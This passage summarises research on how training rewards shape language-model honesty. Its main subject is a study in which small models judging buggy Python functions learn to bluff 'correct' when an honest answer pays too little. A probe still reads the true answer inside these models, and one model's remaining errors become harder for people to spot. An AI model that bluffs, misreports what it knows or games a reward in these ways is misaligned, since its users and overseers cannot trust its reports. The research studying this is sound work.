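The image experiments by Pang and colleagues provide evidence in the other direction. Their models trained on questions with known answers, and no reward depended on free-form descriptions of a whole image. Yet after training that rewarded only accuracy, all three models invented fewer objects in their captions. For the smallest model, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 36.8% to 34.2%. The training questions were about errors in descriptions, however, so the training task was already fairly close to captioning. The same training also made one model's remaining errors harder for people to notice.

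*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) helps explain why results differ. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models to judge Python functions, half of which had a planted bug. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input to expose the bug, and a program then checked that input. It could also answer "correct", which testing can never fully confirm. An input that worked earned a reward of *r*. The answer "correct" always earned a smaller reward, *b*, even if the function had a bug and the answer was a bluff.

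If the model finds a working input with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Honesty should then survive when

*pr*/*b* > 1.

One of the models found a working input 73.5% of the time before this training, so with *r* = 1 it should end up mostly bluffing if *b* is above 0.735. Across experiments on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, most runs with a ratio well below 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing, and no run with a ratio above 1 did.

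When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the reward came from a real check. On the logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, four runs with a real checker ended 68% to 85% honest. Four other runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four collapsed into bluffing. The real checker rewarded the model for getting better at its proofs, and this improvement could raise *p* quickly enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing.

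A larger reward for honest answers does not always help. At a reward ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, because they had learned to report bugs that weren't there. On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov also tried rewarding only answers with a valid proof, and the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout. That method works when both possible answers have a proof, so using it for code would require something like Lean.

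A model that bluffs may still represent the right answer internally. Before the training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. On the easier logic puzzles, this classifier could still read the right answer after the model had learned to bluff. Training had changed what the model reported more than what it represented. If something similar led GPT-5 to substitute the row index in Twiss's experiment, better information about the data would not have prevented it.

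These models had only about three billion parameters, and the researchers measured honesty on the same kinds of task they had used for training. To test whether the effect spreads to other kinds of task, developers could train two copies of one model on the same coding tasks and change only the reward for reporting a missing fact. One copy would earn nothing for the report, as on most benchmarks, and the other would earn partial credit. The developers could then ask both copies about obscure events in local archives, which no automatic grader covers, and check the responses against answers they had looked up. If the first copy invented more answers than the second, and more than the model did before training, the reward on checkable tasks would have changed how the model handles questions it wasn't trained on.
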